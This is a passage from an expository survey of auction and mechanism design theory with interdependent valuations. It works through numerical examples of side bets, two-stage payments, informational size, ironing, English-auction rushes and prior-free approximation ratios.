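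Jehiel and colleagues accept that non-constant rules are possible in this example if the seller can keep the item. The remaining question is which models are typical. Among all possible preferences, it is exceptional for losers not to care who wins, and the impossibility theorem applies again if they care even slightly. Bikhchandani answers that approximately truthful rules would still exist, and that economists routinely assume buyers care only about what they get. That assumption seems reasonable for a painting but less so for a patent licence, since a firm that fails to get one will usually care whether its competitor does.

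### The best use of what bidders will reveal

Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorems still rule out efficiency under Bikhchandani's rules, so Dasgupta and Maskin look for constrained efficiency, the best outcome possible given that bidders won't reveal everything. In the drilling example, the auctioneer can learn each bidder's t_i = q_i − c_i but not q_i and c_i separately, so the best it can do is average over the information that remains hidden. Let w_i(t_1, t_2) be bidder i's expected value given both summaries. The constrained efficient rule gives the tract to the bidder with the higher w_i.

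Dasgupta and Maskin work this out for independent uniform signals, with q_1 between 1 and 2, c_1 between 0 and 1, q_2 between 2 and 3, and c_2 between 0 and 2. A high t_1 may reflect a lot of oil or a low cost, and the average q_1 for a given t_1 is 1 + ½t_1. If t_2 is between 1 and 2, the average q_2 is 2½. In that range,

w_1 = t_1 + 2½ and w_2 = t_2 + 1 + ½t_1.

These functions satisfy single-crossing, because t_1 raises w_1 twice as fast as w_2, and t_2 raises only w_2. Single-crossing also holds outside this range. The generalised Vickrey auction therefore works if we treat the summaries as signals and the w_i as values. If t_2 = 1.8, bidder 1 wins when t_1 is above 0.6 and pays 0.6 + 2½ = 3.1.

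Suppose t_1 = 1 and bidder 2's cost is 0.5. Bidder 1 wins, which is efficient if bidder 1's estimate and cost are (1.2, 0.2). If they are (1.7, 0.7), bidder 2 has the lower cost, and the auction loses 0.2 in welfare. No auction can distinguish between the two cases.

The auction is also truthful only in the Bayesian sense with respect to the underlying signals. If t_2 = 1.8 because q_2 is 2 and c_2 is 0.2, bidder 1 pays 3.1 for a tract worth 3 and would regret winning after learning q_2. The w_i also depend on how signals are distributed, unlike the original valuation functions.

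Dasgupta and Maskin prove in their Proposition 4 that the generalised Vickrey auction is constrained efficient among auctions with regular equilibria if three main conditions hold. Each bidder's own signals must affect that bidder's value only through a single summary t_i. Signals must be independent across bidders, or at least a bidder's beliefs about the others must be the same at all signals with the same summary. The derived values w_i must satisfy single-crossing and some technical conditions. Bikhchandani's example fails the first condition, because the rate at which bidder 1 trades p_1 against c_1 depends on c_2.

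The first condition is more demanding when there are several goods, because the same summary must work for every bundle. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example where it does. Firms bid for power plants whose output and costs everyone knows, and each firm's private information concerns only the future price of electricity. But if a firm has separate information about two plants, one number is unlikely to summarize it.

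Jehiel and Moldovanu find that this kind of reduction to one dimension is simple in only two cases. In the first, the only obstacle is information that matters to others but not to its owner, and the mechanism can ignore it. In the second, each participant cares about only two outcomes, such as winning or losing a single item. With three or more outcomes, the signals that a mechanism must treat alike depend on the mechanism itself, so an auctioneer can't work out the summaries in advance. The auctioneer must search all the rules that satisfy the convexity and cross-derivative constraints for the one with the highest expected welfare. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this problem difficult and leave it for future work.

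## Can correlated signals, later payments or small informational influence remove the conflict?

The impossibility theorems for richer information assume that each bidder's signals are independent of everyone else's, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. It fits oil tracts badly, because two firms that test the same ground tend to get similar results. The auctioneer can then use one firm's report to check the other's.

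### Bets on the other bidders' reports

Suppose two bidders each have a high or a low signal, and their signals match with probability ¾. The auctioneer adds a side bet in which each bidder receives a if their reports match and pays 3a if they don't. If the other bidder is honest, an honest bidder receives ¾a − ¼ × 3a = 0 on average, while a liar receives ¼a − ¾ × 3a = −2a. By raising a, the auctioneer can make the expected loss from lying as large as necessary, while honest bidders still break even on the bet on average.

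In the wildcatter example, suppose firm 1's test shows either 0.8 or 1.5 units of oil, with equal chance, and firm 2 runs a cruder test that agrees with firm 1's three times in four. If firm 1's result is 1.5, the tract should go to firm 2, but firm 1 could gain 2 by reporting 0.8. If *a* is slightly above 1, the bet costs a liar more than 2 on average. If the result is 0.8, firm 1 earns 0.6 by reporting truthfully and keeping the tract. If it lied, it would lose the tract and, on average, money on the bet.

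The earlier impossibility proof relied on firm 1's payment depending only on its report, so the payment cancelled out of the two constraints. Here firm 1's average payment also depends on its true test result, because that result affects what it expects firm 2 to report. However, honesty is optimal only on average. An honest firm 1 pays 3a whenever firm 2's test disagrees with its own, and would then have done better by lying.

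*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) uses lotteries like these to earn the seller as much as if the seller knew what every bidder was willing to pay. In the example, the seller could charge firm 1 the full 0.6 after a report of 0.8 and firm 2 the full 2.5 after a report of 1.5, so neither firm would make any profit on average.

The method requires different signals to lead to sufficiently different beliefs. Each signal that bidder i might have corresponds to a row listing the probabilities of the rivals' possible signals. The rows in the example are (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾). Crémer and McLean's 1985 condition requires the matrix of these rows to have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Their weaker condition for Bayesian truthfulness rules out only weighted sums with non-negative weights. With independent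 signals, all the rows are identical and both conditions fail.

Both conditions also fail if there is a third, middle signal with the row (½, ½), the average of the other two. If a bet's payoff averages zero for an honest bidder with the middle signal, its average payoffs to bidders with the high and low signals must sum to zero. At least one of them could therefore claim the middle signal without losing money on the bet on average.

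### Why sellers don't use such bets

Liu and colleagues observe that even an arbitrarily small correlation can be enough for full extraction, but the bets then become very large. If the two tests agree with probability 0.51, a bet that on average costs an honest firm nothing and a liar 2 has to pay 49 for a match and charge 51 for a mismatch, while the tract is worth at most 2.5.

A firm with limited liability could not pay 51, and a risk-averse firm would not take the bet. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, reports that Crémer and McLean raised both problems. Neeman also reports that Robert later showed that the seller's profit changes continuously with the distribution of signals if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. Since bidders keep some profit when signals are independent, they must also keep some when signals are nearly independent.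 Laffont and Martimort found similar continuity when bidders can collude. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, adds that full extraction fails when payments can depend only on bids.

The auctioneer must also know the bidders' beliefs precisely. If the two tests are actually unrelated, the bet of 49 against 51 costs a firm 1 on average whether it reports honestly or lies.

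Neeman's own objection applies even if bidders are risk-neutral, have unlimited funds and don't collude. A side bet can reveal what a bidder believes about the others, but it reveals the bidder's preferences only if bidders with different preferences always hold different beliefs. In his example, two people decide whether to pay for a public good that each values at either 0 or 1, and each thinks the other has the same value with probability ⅔. Bets can then reveal both values. Neeman adds a third type, who values the good at 0 but has the same beliefs as someone who values it at 1. No bet can separate these two types. If both people reveal the beliefs that go with a value of 1, one person's actual value gives no further information about the other's, and someone who wants the good can again pretend not to.

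How exceptional such cases are depends on which distributions one considers possible. Heifetz and Neeman point out in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) that the usual genericity claim fixes the number of types, which makes the family of distributions non-convex. A convex family contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. If even one distribution in the family has beliefs that don't reveal preferences, so does every mixture that gives it some weight, and full extraction is generically impossible.

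In an auction, Neeman's objection applies more to the seller's revenue than to efficiency. If two types of firm have the same beliefs and differ only in their own drilling costs, the auctioneer can still use second-price bidding to compare those costs. Efficiency is at risk if the types differ in something that matters to rivals, such as a fact about the tract, because a bet can't reveal that fact if it is unrelated to what anyone else knows.

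### Payments after the outcome is known

The impossibility theorems also assume that the auctioneer fixes all payments as soon as bidders have reported their signals. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that an efficient mechanism exists, even with independent signals, if bidders can first observe what the allocation is worth to them:

1. Bidders report their signals.
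2. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that is efficient according to the reports.
3. Bidders find out what the allocation is worth to them and report that value.
4. The auctioneer pays each bidder the total of the values that the others report, minus an amount that this bidder can't influence.

A bidder's own value plus the others' values equals total welfare, so each bidder wants the auctioneer to choose the efficient allocation. Reporting its signal honestly leads to that choice.

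In the original wildcatter example, suppose only firm 1 has tested the tract. If the result is 1.5 and firm 1 reports it truthfully, firm 2 drills, earns 2.5 and reports that profit, and the auctioneer pays firm 1 the same amount. Firm 1 would earn only 2 by claiming 0.8 and drilling itself. If the result is 0.8, firm 1 earns 0.6 by drilling. If it claimed 1.5 instead, firm 2 would drill and earn only 0.4, and firm 1 would receive that amount. For firm 1 to report truthfully, its payment for giving up the tract must be at least 2 in the first case and at most 0.6 in the second, and a payment equal to firm 2's profit meets both conditions.

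The auctioneer can recover the 2.5 by charging firm 2 the profit that firm 1's report predicts. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) note that a generalized version of Mezzetti's mechanism always balances the budget exactly.

The method also works when bidders have several pieces of information. In the earlier drilling example, bidder 1 valued the tract at q_2 + 2 whether its estimate and cost were (5, 3) or (7, 5). Under Mezzetti's payments, if bidder 1 concedes the tract, it is paid an amount equal to bidder 2's value for the tract, which is q_2 + 1 in the first case and q_2 + 3 in the second. Bidder 1 now wants to win in the first case and lose in the second, which is efficient.

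An earlier working paper, *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that two reporting stages can also give bidders the right incentive to acquire information. Suppose firm 1 hasn't yet tested the tract, and results of 0.8 and 1.5 are equally likely. Without a test, the tract should go to firm 2, whose profit would average 1.45. With a test, welfare averages ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 2.5 = 1.55. Firm 1 receives all of this welfare in either case, so it will pay for the test if the test costs less than 0.10, the amount by which testing raises average welfare.

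### Why would the second report be honest?

Firm 2 neither gains nor loses by reporting its profit honestly, because its own payment doesn't depend on that report. But if it reported zero out of spite, or for a small bribe, firm 1 would have an incentive to hide a large reserve. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, consider this indifference a major weakness of Mezzetti's mechanism and propose one in which honesty is strictly better.

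Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, explain the idea and extend it to repeated decisions, such as a hospital hiring outside experts to read scans. They subtract a penalty from each participant's payment:

(reported value − value predicted by the first-stage reports)².

If firm 1 honestly reports 1.5, firm 2's predicted profit is 2.5, and firm 2 loses money by reporting anything else. Any other penalty that is zero when the report matches the prediction and positive otherwise would work.

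However, the penalty encourages agreement with the first-stage reports even if they are false. Suppose the true result is 0.8 but firm 1 reports 1.5. Firm 2 earns 0.4, and reporting this honestly would cost it a penalty of 2.1² = 4.41. If it knows firm 1's report, it will claim a profit of 2.5 instead. Firm 1 then receives 2.5 from the auctioneer, far more than the 0.6 it could have earned honestly. Nath and colleagues therefore keep the first-stage reports secret, and they acknowledge that their mechanism loses its guarantee if the reports become public. Mezzetti's version keeps its guarantee even then, because firm 2 has no reason to make its report agree with firm 1's.

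Secrecy may not be enough with only two firms. Firm 2 wins the tract only if firm 1 reports more than 1 unit, which predicts a profit above 1 for firm 2. If firm 2 then earns 0.4, it can infer that firm 1 lied, and can reduce its own penalty by exaggerating its profit. Honest reporting by both firms is still an equilibrium in the sense that neither gains by lying if the other is always honest. But this requires firm 2 to stay honest even after it learns that firm 1 lied.

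Delay is another practical problem. A hospital soon learns whether an outside expert read its scans well, but an oil company may not learn a field's full value for decades.

### Informational size

In *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (2003), McLean and Postlewaite return to correlated signals and ask when small rewards are enough to induce truthful reports. In their example, three wildcatters compete for a tract whose oil reserve is equally likely to be small or large. Each firm has a private test result, high or low, and a private drilling cost that is unrelated to the reserve. The auctioneer computes every firm's value from the reports, gives the tract to the firm with the highest value, and charges it the second-highest computed value. Firms are therefore tempted to understate the reserve, because a low report reduces their rivals' computed values and so the price they would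 pay. To offset this, the auctioneer pays a reward to every firm whose reported test result agrees with the majority.

Suppose the reserve is either 10 or 20 units, oil sells at 1 a unit, and each test is right 99% of the time. A firm with a high result thinks there is a 97% chance that both rivals also have high results. If they do, a false low report reduces the probability of the large reserve only from almost 1 to 0.99, which lowers the computed values by 0.1. There is also a 2% chance that the rivals' results disagree, in which case the false report is decisive and lowers the computed values by 9.8. On average, lying saves the firm at most 0.29, but it reduces the firm's chance of being in the majority from 99% to 3%. A reward of about 0.30 is therefore enough to keep the firm honest.

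McLean and Postlewaite define a bidder's informational size by how far a false report can shift the probabilities of the possible states, here the two reserves. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. Informational size is the smallest ε such that, for every true signal and every false report, the bidder assigns probability at most ε to a shift larger than ε. If signals are 99% accurate, the shift is just under 0.02 when a firm's rivals agree with each other. They disagree with probability of about 0.02, so each firm's informational size is about 0.02.

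A small informational size is not enough by itself, as the same example shows with less accurate tests:

| Accuracy of each test | Informational size | Most a lie can save on average | Drop in the chance of a reward | Sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| **90%** | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| **51%** | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 500 |

With 51% accuracy, a report barely affects the computed values, but a liar is almost as likely to be in the majority as an honest firm. The reward works only if a bidder's beliefs about rivals' signals vary enough with the bidder's own signal. McLean and Postlewaite measure this variability by the smallest difference between a bidder's beliefs at any two signals.

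Their Theorem 1 shows that if any two signals give a bidder different beliefs, and this holds for every bidder, then suitable rewards make the auction efficient and truthful in the Bayesian sense, though the rewards may be large. It also shows that the rewards can be kept below any positive ceiling, however low, if the largest informational size is at most δ times the smallest variability, where δ > 0 depends on the ceiling.

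The theorem doesn't require single-crossing. It also allows each bidder to have both a signal about the item and a private cost, a combination that rules out efficiency when signals are independent. Once the rewards have led bidders to reveal their signals about the item, the only private information left is each bidder's cost, which second-price bidding can elicit.

The condition on beliefs is weaker than Crémer and McLean's. If the three signals have beliefs (¾, ¼), (½, ½) and (¼, ¾), the auctioneer can pay 1 for a high report when the rival's signal is high, 1 for a low report when the rival's signal is low, and ⅝ for a middle report regardless. An honest bidder with a high or low signal earns ¾ on average and would earn at most ⅝ by lying. One with the middle signal earns ⅝ and would average only ½ by lying. The auctioneer hasn't extracted all the bidders' profits, but has made honesty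 optimal without charging them for wrong guesses.

McLean and Postlewaite concede that, in their example, these rewards also allow an equilibrium in which everyone reports a low result, since everyone is then in the majority. As the number of bidders grows, each bidder's reward can shrink, but the total need not. The method doesn't help with the original wildcatters, because only firm 1 has run a test and there is no other result to compare its report with.

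McLean and Postlewaite also sympathize with the complaint that real bidders could not report everything they know. They suggest that bidders could instead forecast the highest bid anyone else will make, and receive a reward if the forecast is close. The auctioneer would publish the forecasts so that bidders could infer one another's information, and then hold an ordinary second-price auction.

### Honesty given what the auction reveals

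Another response is to require less than ex post truthfulness. Jehiel and colleagues define posterior implementation as requiring a bidder's strategy to remain optimal given the information the mechanism makes available, but not necessarily given every signal. They show by example that posterior implementation can be possible where ex post implementation is generically impossible.

The constrained efficient auction for the two-part oil tract illustrates the difference because it reveals bidder 2's estimate minus cost, but not the estimate itself. If bidder 1 has a summary of 1 and pays 3.1, bidder 1 still expects the tract to be worth 3.5 and could regret winning only after learning the estimate. Posterior implementation lets an auction use some of the bidders' information, but it can't restore full efficiency here, because Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem applies even to Bayesian truthfulness.

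### When neighbours know each other's values

Bidders may also know some of one another's signals. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies a group in which people know their own value for a good and those of their neighbours in a network. There are no payments, but the others benefit more when the person who receives the good values it more, as when a team does better under a more capable manager. Person i gets v_i from receiving the good and α_i v_j if person j receives it, with α_i between 0 and 1.

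An efficient and ex post truthful mechanism exists if and only if everyone has at least one neighbour. Neighbours' reports can then contradict a lie, and the organizer can respond by withholding the good, which hurts everyone. However, neighbours might agree on the same lie.

Makihara therefore also considers a stricter requirement, that the outcome be efficient in every equilibrium, whatever people believe about one another. This is possible if and only if at least two people are connected to everyone else. In the mechanism for two people, for example, each either claims to have the higher value or concedes. If only one claims, that person gets the good. If both concede, nobody gets it. If both claim and each α_i is ½, each gets a third of the good, or a one-third chance of it, and the organizer destroys the rest.

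Suppose the values are 0.9 and 0.6. If the second person claims, the first person gets 0.4 by claiming and 0.3 by conceding. Claiming is also better for the first person if the second concedes, so the first person always claims. The second person then gets 0.35 by claiming and 0.45 by conceding, so they concede. The scheme depends on people benefiting from one another's success, which rival oil firms normally don't.

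Each of these approaches drops an assumption of the impossibility results:

| Approach | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| **Side bets** | Signals are independent |
| **Two-stage payments** | Payments can't depend on the values that bidders experience |
| **Small rewards** | Signals are independent |
| **Posterior implementation** | Honesty must be optimal at every combination of signals |
| **Networks** | Only the bidder who holds a signal knows it |

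## What is the best average welfare when efficiency is out of reach?

An auctioneer who can use neither side bets nor two-stage payments has to accept some loss of welfare when single-crossing fails. The second best is the highest expected welfare that a truthful rule can reach. To find it, the auctioneer compares all the rules under which a bidder's chance of winning never falls as that bidder's signal rises. The best rule depends on how signals are distributed, because a rule that does well at some signals does badly at others.

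### The wildcatters again

The wildcatters' values are v_1 = 2s_1 − 1 and v_2 = 3s_1 − 2, and only firm 1 knows s_1. Suppose s_1 is uniform between 2/3, where firm 2 just breaks even, and 2. The efficient rule picks firm 1 below s_1 = 1 and firm 2 above it. Its average welfare is

¾ × [∫ (2s − 1) ds from 2/3 to 1 + ∫ (3s − 2) ds from 1 to 2] = 49/24,

or about 2.04. The average reserve is 4/3, so always choosing firm 2 gives 3 × 4/3 − 2 = 2, and always choosing firm 1 gives 5/3.

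No truthful rule achieves average welfare above 2. Choosing firm 1 instead of firm 2 changes welfare by v_1 − v_2 = 1 − s_1, which is positive only for small reserves. But under a truthful rule, firm 1's chance of winning cannot fall as the reserve grows. Any such rule is equivalent to a lottery over cutoffs, where firm 1 wins whenever s_1 is above the cutoff c. The average change in welfare above c is −c/2, which is negative for every possible c. The auctioneer should therefore ignore firm 1's information and always give the tract to firm 2. This loses 1/24 on average, or about 2% of efficient welfare.

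The loss is small because firm 1 has the higher value only a quarter of the time, and then by at most 1/3. Other distributions are less forgiving:

| Reserve s_1 | Efficient | Always firm 1 | Always firm 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform from 2/3 to 2** | 2.04 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2% |
| **Uniform from 2/3 to 4/3** | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% |
| **2/3 (90% of the time) or 4 (10%)** | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23% |

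In the last two rows, the firms are equally good on average, so knowing the distribution doesn't help the auctioneer choose between them. With these costs and no reserve below 2/3, the loss can come close to 25% but never reach it.

The loss can be larger when the values differ more. In the earlier house example, Bob values a sound house at 11 and an unsound one at 10, while Alice values them at 100 and 1. If one house in ten is sound, efficient welfare averages 19. The second best is to always choose Alice, which gives 10.9, a loss of 43%. With two bidders, the loss can never exceed 50%, because efficient welfare is at most the sum of the two bidders' average values, and an auctioneer who knows which average is larger can secure it by always choosing that bidder.

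### Ironing

Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci solve the problem for any number of bidders, on the condition that the item must be sold. They again assume independent signals and additive values:

v_i = t_i(s_i) + q_1(s_1) + ... + q_n(s_n).

The q terms are the same whoever wins, so the efficient winner is the bidder with the highest t_i. For the wildcatters, t_1 is 1 − s_1 and t_2 is zero. The paper notes that without additivity, the set of rules that are truthful in the Bayesian sense has no tractable description.

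If every t_i rises with s_i, the efficient rule is truthful. If some t_i falls over some signals, the solution is to "iron" it, which means replacing it with its average over a range around the fall, wide enough that the result never falls. The item then goes to the bidder with the highest ironed value. For the wildcatters, t_1 falls everywhere, so its ironed value is its overall average, −1/3, and firm 2 always wins.

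The second best can also use part of the information. One of Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci's examples corresponds to the sale in which only the art dealer can tell whether the painting is genuine. Let each bidder's liking for the painting be uniform between 0 and 1. Half of such paintings are genuine, and being genuine adds 1 to both bidders' values. The dealer's t is the dealer's liking. It rises to 1 as the dealer's value for a fake rises to 1, then drops to 0 where genuine paintings begin and rises again as the dealer's value increases further.

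| Dealer's value | Painting | Dealer's liking | Ironed liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to ½** | Fake | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ |
| **½ to 1** | Fake | ½ to 1 | ½ |
| **1 to 1½** | Genuine | 0 to ½ | ½ |
| **1½ to 2** | Genuine | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 |

Suppose the rival's liking is 0.6. Efficiency requires the dealer to win with a value of 0.9 and lose with a value of 1.1. Under the ironed rule, the dealer loses in both cases, but would win in both if the rival's liking were 0.4. Average welfare is 55/48, or about 1.15, compared with 1.17 under the efficient rule and 1 if the same bidder always won.

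The general way to find the right range is to rescale the signal so that it is uniform between 0 and 1, plot the running total H_i(s_i) = ∫ t_i(z) dz from 0 to s_i, and draw the highest convex curve that never rises above H_i. The slope of this curve is the ironed t_i. Myerson used the same technique in 1981 to find the auction with the highest revenue. It works here because a truthful rule's welfare equals what it would be if the ironed values were the real ones, minus a penalty if a bidder's average chance of winning rises within an ironed range. Choosing the bidder with the highest ironed value maximizes the first term, and keeping each bidder's chance of winning constant within each ironed range makes the penalty zero.

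### The English auction with two bidders

To iron the values, the auctioneer has to know the distribution of signals. With two bidders, an ordinary English auction can reach the same result without that knowledge.

Firm 1 knows what the tract is worth to it, so it stays in until the price reaches that value, v_1 = 2s_1 − 1. If firm 2 outlasts it, firm 2 pays v_1 for a tract worth v_2 and earns v_2 − v_1. This profit equals the welfare gain from firm 2 winning instead of firm 1, so firm 2 maximises expected welfare by maximising its own expected profit. With s_1 uniform between 2/3 and 2, firm 2 earns 1/3 on average by staying in until firm 1 quits, so it does so and always wins.

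Firm 2 may regret this. If the reserve is 0.8, it pays 0.6 for a tract worth 0.4. It accepts such losses because it makes larger profits when firm 1 quits at a high price. The equilibrium is therefore Bayesian and changes with firm 2's beliefs, although the auction's rules don't depend on them.

When each bidder has information that affects the other's value, Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci show that the auction still has an equilibrium that reaches the second best, provided the signals are affiliated and the second-best rule is monotone and uses no lottery. But it may also have worse equilibria. Suppose the bidders' values are v_1 = s_1 + 1½s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + 2s_1, with independent signals uniform between 0 and 1. Under the second-best rule, bidder 2 always wins and welfare averages 1½. This happens if bidder 1 bids s_1 and bidder 2 bids s_2 + 2. If bidder 1 instead bids s_1 + 1½ and bidder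 2 bids s_2, neither gains by deviating, but bidder 1 always wins and welfare averages 1¼.

### Why a third bidder can cause a rush

Now suppose an incumbent with value s_1 + ½ faces two entrants with values s_2 + 2s_1 and s_3 + 2s_1. The three signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The incumbent's t is ½ − s_1, which averages zero, so the second best always gives the item to the entrant with the higher signal.

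Suppose the entrants' signals are 0.3 and 0.2, and the incumbent quits at a price of 0.6. The entrants infer that s_1 is 0.1, so the item is worth only 0.5 and 0.4 to them, and both quit at once. The auctioneer has to break the tie by lot, and half the time the item goes to the entrant who values it less.

The entrants could avoid the tie if the one with the lower signal quit before the price reached ½, the lowest price at which the incumbent might leave. But that entrant has no reason to quit, because outlasting the incumbent costs 1 on average and yields an item worth 1 + s_3 on average. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci prove that no equilibrium of this auction reaches the second best if bidders avoid dominated strategies. However, the English auction can reach the second best in a variant where the entrants' signals also add enough to everyone's value.

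*Inefficient rushes in auctions* (Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci, 2018) extends the negative result to a general model with one informed incumbent and several entrants. It cites the British auction of 3G mobile licences as anecdotal evidence of rushes, because the first bidder withdrew in round 94 and four more followed almost immediately.

Their remedy is a two-round auction. All bidders submit sealed bids, and the top two may then raise theirs. The higher final bid wins, and the winner pays the lower one. If the incumbent isn't among the top two, the remaining entrants learn that the market is probably small, but they can't withdraw their first bids. An entrant's first bid rises with its signal, so the better entrant wins and there is no tie. Bidders learn less during the sale than they would in an English auction, which helps here. Sellers have used this format in the privatisations of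 ENI and Telebras and in Nigeria's 2007 auction of 800 MHz spectrum. For sales with several incumbents, Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci propose a longer auction that also uses earlier bids to break ties. It improves on the English auction, but it isn't known whether it reaches the second best.

### Leaving the item unsold

An auctioneer who may keep the item can sometimes achieve still higher average welfare, even when every bidder values the item and the auctioneer does not. Suppose two collectors bidding for a painting have values v_i = s_i + 2s_j, and each signal is independently 1 or 11 with equal chance. If the signals differ, the painting is worth 23 to the collector with the low signal and 13 to the other. Let b be the chance that the collector with the low signal wins in this case, and suppose the auctioneer treats the collectors alike.

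If the auctioneer always sells, a collector's average chance of winning is ¼ + ½b with a low signal and ½(1 − b) + ¼ with a high one. Truthfulness requires the first chance to be no greater than the second, so b can be at most ½. Average welfare is then 18, compared with 20.5 under the efficient rule.

The auctioneer can raise average welfare by keeping the painting when both collectors report 1. This reduces a low-signal collector's average chance of winning to ½b, so b can rise to ¾. A painting worth 3 goes unused a quarter of the time, which lowers average welfare by 0.75. But the better collector wins more often when the signals differ, which adds 1.25, so average welfare rises to 18.5.

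*On the optimality of not allocating* (Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci, 2014) derives the best rule for the same valuation functions when signals are uniform between 0 and 1. The auctioneer keeps the item whenever the two signals sum to less than ¼. This raises average welfare by only 1/192 over the 3/2 from a coin toss. A reserve price or entry fee can't reproduce the rule, because each collector would have to decide whether to take part from their own signal alone, and the rule depends on the sum. Withholding the item doesn't help in the wildcatter or art-dealer examples, because the uninformed bidder's t never falls and the item never has negative value to that bidder.

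The choice between notions of truthfulness also matters when the auctioneer can withhold the item. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci point out that if the item must be sold, at least one second-best rule in their model is ex post truthful. The rule that withholds the painting is not ex post truthful, because against a rival whose signal is 11, a collector's chance of winning falls from ¾ to ½ as their own signal rises from 1 to 11. Ex post truthfulness would keep b at ½, and withholding the painting would then bring no benefit.

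### Common-value goods without payments

The two notions also lead to different results when efficiency is attainable but the designer wants something else. Sato and Shirakawa (2025, *Managing Learning Structures*, since retitled *Allocating Common-Value Goods*) consider a good, such as a new vaccine, that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to everyone who takes it. There is enough for everybody, and nobody pays. Each person i has a private signal, the probability s_i that the good is worth +1, and the signals are independent conditional on the true value. The designer wants as many people as possible to take the good, perhaps because vaccination protects others, but nobody will take part at an expected loss.

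They prove that some optimal mechanism has a threshold form. It divides a person's possible signals into intervals. Within each interval, the person gets the good with a fixed probability if the other people's signals are favourable enough, and otherwise gets nothing. With two people and signals uniform between 0 and 1, person 1's allocation is as follows:

- If s_1 is below 3/8, person 1 never gets the good.
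- If s_1 is between 3/8 and 3/4, person 1 gets it when s_2 is at least 1/4.
- If s_1 is above 3/4, person 1 gets it when s_1 + s_2 is at least 1, which is when the combined evidence favours the good.

Someone with a signal of 3/8 would refuse the good on their own evidence. But if they are offered it, they learn that the other person's signal is at least 1/4, and the probability that the good is worth +1 rises to exactly ½. If person 1's signal is 0.5 and person 2's is 0.3, person 1 gets the good even though the combined evidence is against taking it. Person 1 accepts because they learn only that s_2 is at least 1/4.

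An ex post truthful mechanism can't exploit person 1's ignorance of s_2. Honesty must be optimal for person 1 even if they know that s_2 is, say, 0.3, and a person who knew that would choose whichever report gave the lowest chance of receiving the good. That lowest chance has to be zero, since otherwise the most pessimistic people would expect a loss and stay away. Sato and Shirakawa therefore find that the best ex post truthful mechanism is the efficient one, which gives person 1 the good only when s_1 + s_2 is at least 1. Each person then receives it with probability 0.500, compared with 0.526 under the optimal Bayesian mechanism. The Bayesian mechanism provides the good more often but lowers a person's average payoff from 0.333 to 0.298.

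The optimal mechanism excludes people with low signals even when the combined evidence favours the good. If it offered them the good only when the other person was very optimistic, people with middling signals would understate their own to get the same safe offer, and fewer people would take the good overall. Requiring a small payment or a short wait for that offer makes it less attractive to people with middling signals, so the designer no longer needs to exclude any range of signals. If the designer can also pay people, there is a mechanism in which everyone always takes the good and the payments average zero.

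## How much welfare can be guaranteed without knowing the distribution of signals?

An auctioneer who doesn't know how likely each signal is can't work out the second best. Computer scientists therefore look for truthful rules that do reasonably well even at the worst combination of signals. They measure a rule by its approximation ratio, which is the highest value divided by the expected value of the bidder the rule chooses, at the combination where this quotient is largest. An efficient rule has a ratio of 1, and a rule with a ratio of 2 secures at least half of the highest value at every combination, on average over its own coin tosses. Such a guarantee is prior-free because it doesn't depend on the probabilities of signals.

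In the earlier house example from Loiseau and colleagues, only Bob knows whether the house is sound. Three rules that ignore his report compare as follows:

| Rule | Welfare if unsound (highest value 10) | Welfare if sound (highest value 100) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Alice** | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| **Always Bob** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Coin toss** | 5.5 | 55 | 1.82 |

As before, the conflict is unavoidable only if Bob's value varies with his signal, so suppose a sound house is worth a few pennies more to him than an unsound one. A truthful rule then can't give him a lower chance of winning when the house is sound. Apart from those pennies, no truthful rule has a better ratio than the coin toss. Suppose one house in eleven is sound. Always choosing Alice and always choosing Bob both give average welfare of 10, and giving Bob only the sound houses gives less than 2. Every truthful rule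 is a mixture of these three, so none averages more than 10. Always choosing the person who values the house more would average 18.2, which is 1.82 times as much. A rule that falls short by this factor on average must fall short by at least as much in one of the two cases, sound or unsound.

### With no condition on the values

The house is one case of a construction by Eden and colleagues. Let Bob's value be r, and let Alice's be 1 for an unsound house and r² for a sound one. A deterministic rule, which uses no lottery, can give the unsound house to Alice, whose value for it is 1/r of Bob's. If it gives Bob the unsound house instead, truthfulness requires it to give him the sound one too, and his value for that is 1/r of Alice's. Either way, the rule achieves at most 1/r of the highest value for one of the two houses. Since r can be arbitrarily large, deterministic rules can't guarantee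 any fixed share of the highest value.

Lotteries do better. If the auctioneer ignores the reports and picks one of the n bidders at random, the bidder with the highest value wins with probability 1/n, so the ratio is at most n. Eden and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee a better ratio without some condition on the valuation functions.

In the construction, each signal is 0 or 1. Bidder i's value is 1 if all the other bidders have a signal of 1 and 0 otherwise, plus, as with Bob, a tiny amount that rises with i's own signal. Suppose all the signals are 1. The chances of winning sum to at most 1, so some bidder wins with probability at most 1/n. If that bidder's signal drops to 0, everyone else's value falls to about zero, and this bidder, whose value is still about 1, is the only one worth choosing. But in a truthful mechanism, a bidder's chance of winning can't rise when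 their own signal falls, so this bidder still wins with probability at most 1/n.

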